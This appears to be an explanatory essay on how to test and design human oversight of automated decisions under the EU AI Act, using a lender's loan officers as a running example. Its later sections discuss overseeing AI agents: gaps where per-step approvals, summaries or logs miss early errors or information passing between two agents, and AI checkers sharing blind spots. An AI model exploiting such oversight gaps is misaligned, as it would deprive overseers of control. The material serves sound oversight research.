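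On this account, anyone with the power, the knowledge and the self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. That helps explain why it is unfair to use someone who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent the harm as a moral crumple zone. People also seem to sense whether they were in a position to be responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

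It is hard to test whether a reviewer knows "enough", because Sterz and colleagues define this as knowing what she needs to achieve her aims. An inspector can't tell from a loan officer's training record whether she meets this condition, and would have to check whether she catches errors. The paper also leaves open how effective an overseer must be in a particular setting. Its argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show that people who meet the conditions perform better.

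Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions and break down the knowledge an overseer needs. The relevant information must be available to her, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant because it used last year's payslip. The loan officer can catch this only if the new payslip is in the file, she sees that the dates differ, and she realises that the difference could change the result. The framework also divides the power to intervene into the officer's own authority and skill, and the feasibility of intervening, which depends on the cost and the time available.

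The framework also includes a template for documenting who monitors what and who can step in. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two overseers might each rely on the other to act. The trials didn't measure whether using the template led anyone to catch more errors.

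### What an inspector could check

An inspector visiting the lender could turn the four conditions into checks like these:

| Condition | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Have an officer reverse a dummy refusal and follow it to the final letter | The refusal goes out anyway |
| Epistemic access | Ask officers what a score means, which data it used and where it tends to be wrong | They can't answer, or can't open the payslips |
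| Self-control | Compare workloads, shift lengths and the time spent on each file | Officers close files faster than anyone could read them |
| Fitting intentions | Read the bonus rules and find out what happened to officers who overrode the system | Officers lose pay for working slowly or disagreeing |

Intentions are the hardest to inspect, and Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 of the AI Act barely addresses them. But an inspector can examine incentives. For example, a hiring manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct unfairness if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A duty to explain every override could make a reviewer more careful, or discourage her from overriding at all, as it may have done in the Polish job centres. The EU's Platform Work Directive partly addresses this problem by forbidding platforms to punish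 staff for overriding automated decisions.

Job design may help too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job satisfaction, links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy. It suggests that a motivating job could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, though such a job can't rule out bad ones.

Checks of this kind are fairly easy to run, but a lender could pass them all with officers who miss most errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes an even simpler checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much and whether there is a stop button. The paper suggests adding an empirical test where a checklist gives an unclear answer, but a clear answer can also be wrong about whether the oversight works.

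### Sensitivity and threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell what they are looking for from things that resemble it. Suppose every file arouses some suspicion in the loan officer. Files that the system got wrong arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them look fine and some correct ones look odd. Her sensitivity is how well her suspicion separates the wrong files from the correct ones. Her threshold is how suspicious she must be before she intervenes.

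If H is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and F is the share of right outputs she overrides, the standard measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity, and a higher c means greater reluctance to intervene.

Suppose the lender's system makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Its officers then receive either a general warning that the system makes mistakes or a note on each file showing which payslip the system used. The figures are invented, but they follow from the formulas:

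| Officers | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | d′ | c | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 | 85 |
| After the warning | 80% | 15% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 155 |
| With the note on payslips | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 65 |

The warning made the officers more suspicious of every file but didn't help them identify the wrong ones. They caught 20 more errors but reversed 90 more correct decisions, so their review now does more harm than good. The note made them better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones. Counting only the errors caught would make the warning and the note look equally effective.

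Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias may have this problem. Awareness might make an officer look harder at the evidence, which could increase her sensitivity, but it might only make her quicker to disagree. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome, so no single threshold is right for every task. It adds that a person should be readier to conclude that something is there when a useful system gives an alert than when it stays silent. Some deference to a machine is therefore reasonable.

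Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed that a system's design can move people's thresholds without an obvious effect on their performance. They asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the AI's evidence but got no recommendation.

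People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, especially if the recommendation came with an explanation. Their sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, but they tended to make a different kind of mistake. In a criminal investigation, a similar shift would mean more false accusations and fewer missed suspects, with about the same total number of errors. The group without recommendations kept a threshold close to that of people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, versus 28.9 seconds for people given a simple recommendation.

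Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are as susceptible as novices goes beyond their evidence, because their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more about the task than others. They also studied recommendations rather than warnings, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a warning would have.

### A test with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance* describes one empirical test that records whether overseers detect a system's errors and override them correctly while monitoring it for a set period. A regulator could require a lender to run this test during normal work. Airports already do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether the screeners notice.

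Suppose five loan officers each review 300 of the system's decisions a day, or 30,000 in total over 20 working days. The tester mixes in 500 files for which experts have confirmed whether the system's decision is right. It is wrong in 100 of them and right in 400, so each officer sees about one of these 100 errors a day. The officers don't know which files belong to the test, and the software intercepts their answers on those files before any letter goes out.

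If the officers catch 60 of the 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 50% to 69%. A regulator with a pass mark of 40% could safely pass the lender, and one with a pass mark of 75% could fail it. If the pass mark were 65%, the test would have to continue. The estimate for any single officer is much less precise. An officer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors also has a 60% catch rate, but her interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

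The 400 correct files are used to measure false overrides. If the officers reverse 20 of them, their false override rate is 5%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 8%. With a catch rate of 60%, their review reduces the total number of errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 8% of cases. Below that error rate, the lender would make fewer errors without the officers, even if it passed a test of how many errors they catch.

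The tester should also record the time spent on each file. An officer who handles 300 files in an eight-hour day without breaks has 96 seconds for each. If a careful review takes six minutes, she can complete only 80 a day. The lender could repeat the test with a daily limit of 80 files. If the officers then caught 85% of the errors, the workload would probably be the problem, and the lender, as the deployer, would be responsible for it. If they still caught only 60%, the cause might be the software's interface, missing information or poor training.

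This distinction matters under the AI Act, which divides oversight duties between providers and deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Testing officers at their own desks would include the context, which a provider can't fully reproduce in a test before sale.

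### How the test can mislead

The planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. An expert who invents an error might change an applicant's income from €2,400 to €240, which is obvious to anyone who reads the file. Past errors that the lender discovered through complaints would be more realistic, but a test built from them would leave out the errors nobody noticed.

Officers may also behave differently once they suspect a test. They might read more carefully for a month, or reverse anything that looks odd, which would raise both the catch rate and false overrides. Planting many errors makes them more likely to suspect a test. If the system is normally wrong once in 1,000 decisions, planting 100 errors in 30,000 files would make errors more than four times as frequent. Spreading the test over a year would help, but the lender would wait longer for a result.

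Some errors are hard to see, so a low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias. To separate the two explanations, the tester could give the same files to comparable officers without the system's decision. Bauer cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed a knee injury from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The remaining errors would need a remedy other than warning people about trusting machines.

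Some questions have no agreed right answer against which to test an overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which the provider's own standard might treat as unfair. But it is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept that standard, and therefore whether letting the result stand would be a mistake. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would also have removed the difference.

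The test also leaves out other purposes of oversight, such as giving applicants a hearing or noticing patterns across many files. Unless the tester weights errors by severity, it also counts them all equally, so the 40 missed errors could include every one that would have made a family lose its home.

Despite these weaknesses, the test would provide direct evidence of what reviewers do when the system is wrong, which training certificates can't. It is most useful for decisions that experts can confidently call right or wrong. A poor result is more informative than a good one, because officers who miss 80 of 100 obvious errors are unlikely to do better with subtle ones.

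### Checks before, during and after use

Green would place the most important check before an agency adopts an algorithm, when the agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the algorithm would have a smaller role if the decision called for a lot of judgement about individuals, or if nobody had properly validated the algorithm. An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would need experiments showing that people could provide it, usually with members of the public first and then with the staff who would use the system.

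The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

The failures of existing oversight give Green a good reason to demand evidence first, but they don't show that public approval leads to better choices of algorithm. A council could approve a popular system that staff can't oversee. The procedure would also delay useful systems and take up a lot of officials' time, so Green would reserve it for high-stakes uses. He designed it for government, and a private lender has no council to approve its systems.

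Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and wants institutions designed with this in mind. He takes the idea from democracies, which make power safer by distrusting the people who hold it. His principles include justification, periodical mandates and collective decisions. At the lender, officers might have to give reasons, be reappointed periodically to keep the role, and share some decisions with a colleague.

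Support for sharing decisions comes mainly from democratic theory, and the practice takes staff time. Its effect also depends on the voting rule. Suppose two officers each catch 60% of errors and wrongly reverse 5% of correct decisions, and their mistakes are independent. If either can override the system, together they catch 84% of errors but reverse almost 10% of correct decisions. If both must agree to override it, they reverse almost no correct decisions but catch only 36% of errors. In practice the second officer usually adds less, because two people with the same training and the same file tend to miss the same things.

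Mandatory tests provide more direct evidence. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the AI Act's conformity assessments, which high-risk systems must pass before sale, should include randomised trials of whether people can oversee the system. It argued that if oversight couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its existing form. The Act doesn't require such trials, but the draft European standard on oversight has a section on testing for automation bias.

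The main burden is expert time. If experts need half an hour to confirm each of the 500 files in the lender's test, preparation takes 250 hours. *How to Test for Compliance* adds that organisations would need people who know how to run such studies, and might have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies would find this especially difficult. A regulator could reduce the burden by building a shared set of test files for common tasks, though officers and software companies might eventually learn the files.

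An audit of accepted cases and overrides does not require artificial errors. If an auditor decides each case in a random sample of 300 accepted cases again and finds no errors, the true error rate among accepted cases is probably below about 1%. At 20 minutes a case, that takes 100 hours. A large enough sample can also reveal patterns across groups, but the audit finds mistakes only after they have affected people. An audit is probably the best place for the lender to start, because a system that makes hardly any errors may not justify a more expensive test.

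The EDPS's guidance costs the least, and organisations can use it to design the officer's job. But an organisation can follow it without learning whether its reviewers catch errors, so the guidance works better alongside an audit than in place of one.

Bauer suggests that a provider could signal that its human backup works by promising to pay a large sum if it fails. This would be expensive for a provider whose backup did not work in practice. He supports the idea with a mathematical model that uses calibrated figures, and he knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human capability as an interest that would justify such a penalty. A customer would also have to prove the failure, which is difficult when nobody has measured what the reviewers do.

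### When the AI is an agent

Most of these proposals assume that a system produces an output and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent instead takes a series of actions towards a goal, choosing each step in light of the previous ones. For example, a lender might tell an agent to process Ana's loan application. The agent could open her bank statements, ask her employer to confirm her salary, order a credit report, calculate what she can afford and send her a decision. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and the action the agent takes. They argue that limits on what an agent may do must apply when it acts.

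Existing law fits such a process awkwardly. Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether "a decision" was solely automated, but the agent makes many choices before the letter to Ana. If it discards her freelance income early and everything later depends on that, the early step may be the one that matters. Article 22 might cover that step under the SCHUFA judgment, in which the CJEU treated a score as a decision when the lender drew strongly on it. It is uncertain whether the court would extend this reasoning to a step inside a single organisation's agent.

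Using Article 14's stop button can also leave a task half finished. If an agent is moving a customer to a new repayment plan and someone stops it after it has cancelled the old plan but before it has set up the new one, the customer has no plan. Bringing an agent to "a safe state" may require it to finish a task or undo earlier steps, and the provider has to design for that in advance.

Approving every step is rarely practical. If the agent takes 200 actions on a complicated case and an officer spends 96 seconds on each, she needs more than five hours. But leaving the steps unchecked is risky even if the agent is very reliable. If each action has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, there is about an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 actions. Many of those errors would be harmless, and the agent might correct some itself, but the officer doesn't know which ones.

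Often the overseer is an ordinary user rather than a trained officer. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) studies agents that act for individuals, who have to judge for themselves whether an action would reveal too much. An inspector can't order training for these users or limit their workload, so more of the protection has to come from the provider's design.

### What approvals and records can establish

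A sensible compromise is to require human approval mainly before actions that are expensive or hard to undo. The lender's agent could collect documents freely but would need an officer's permission to refuse a loan, move money or report a missed payment to a credit agency. Each approval would show that a person with authority allowed that particular action before it took effect.

Reviewing the agent's final summary wouldn't show that the earlier steps were sound. If the agent misread Ana's payslip at step 12, the summary it gives the officer at step 200 may state the wrong income in a clear sentence. To catch the error, the officer would need a link to the payslip and enough time to open it. The lender could also pick a few cases at random and have someone check every step. A planted-error test should include errors both early in the process and in the final answer, because an officer who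 catches the late ones may be unable to see the early ones.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers whether a human was able to intervene in an AI agent's actions. A basic log lists the actions, when they took place and whether the agent had permission. To show whether a human could have intervened, it must also record who had the authority to stop the action at that moment and how much time they had. If an agent sent 400 refusals in three seconds, or the only manager who could stop it was on a flight, the log might look complete even though no one could have stopped the agent.

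Janssen's second example involves two agents at a financial company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted on its own, but the company breaks its own rules if confidential information passes from the first agent to the second and on to the traders. Someone approving the actions one at a time would see nothing wrong. To find the breach, an investigator needs a record that labels the documents as confidential and traces where their contents went. A tamper-proof log that lacks this information would not reveal the breach.

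Janssen argues only that such information is necessary. A detailed record may still be false or incomplete, and it can't trace information through everything that happens inside a model, or through a summary that drops its sources. He plans an experiment in which experts would answer such questions using a basic log, a log that traces information, or one that also contains legal labels, but he hasn't reported results. So far he supports his claim with logic rather than test results, and the logic is fairly convincing for these examples because nobody can read a fact from a record that doesn't contain it.

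### When the reviewer can't judge the work

An agent may produce work that its reviewer can't evaluate, such as a large program or a financial model in a field she doesn't know. Her sensitivity, in signal detection terms, is close to zero. If she rejects 10% of the agent's outputs, she rejects about 10% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions are wrong, she would correct five errors and introduce 95. A warning would only lead her to reject more outputs at random. More authority wouldn't help either, because she already has the power to intervene but lacks the knowledge to use it well.

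Sometimes an overseer can check an agent's result without following its reasoning. She may not understand how the agent wrote a program, but she can run it on cases where she knows the answer. A lender can check an agent's predictions against whether customers later repaid their loans, but it can't do this for applicants it refused. This works best when good results are easy to recognise and a failure during testing harms nobody.

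A second AI system could look for errors, but it might miss the same ones as the first. In Bauer's model, the system that produces the work and the one that checks it may rely on the same underlying AI model. The planted-error test can measure this problem. If the checking system catches 95% of errors that people invented but only 30% of those the first system made by itself, the higher figure is a poor measure of its value in practice.

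People who rely on AI may also lose the expertise they need to oversee it, because they get less practice at the work, as Gaube and colleagues point out. The lender could have its officers decide some applications without the agent and compare their results from year to year. This would take time, and some of those decisions might be worse than the agent's, but the lender would find out whether it still had anyone who could take over.

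If nobody can judge the agent's work, the remaining protection is to limit what it can do. Gaube and colleagues suggest people may be unable to oversee several interacting agents in real time, and that such systems might need guardrails before deployment. The lender could cap the amount an agent may move, deny it access to medical information, or delay its actions so someone can reverse them. A person can set these limits without understanding each step. But Ana can't tell from a spending cap whether the agent assessed her fairly, and if no one at the lender can work that out, giving her a reviewer would satisfy her right to human intervention only formally.
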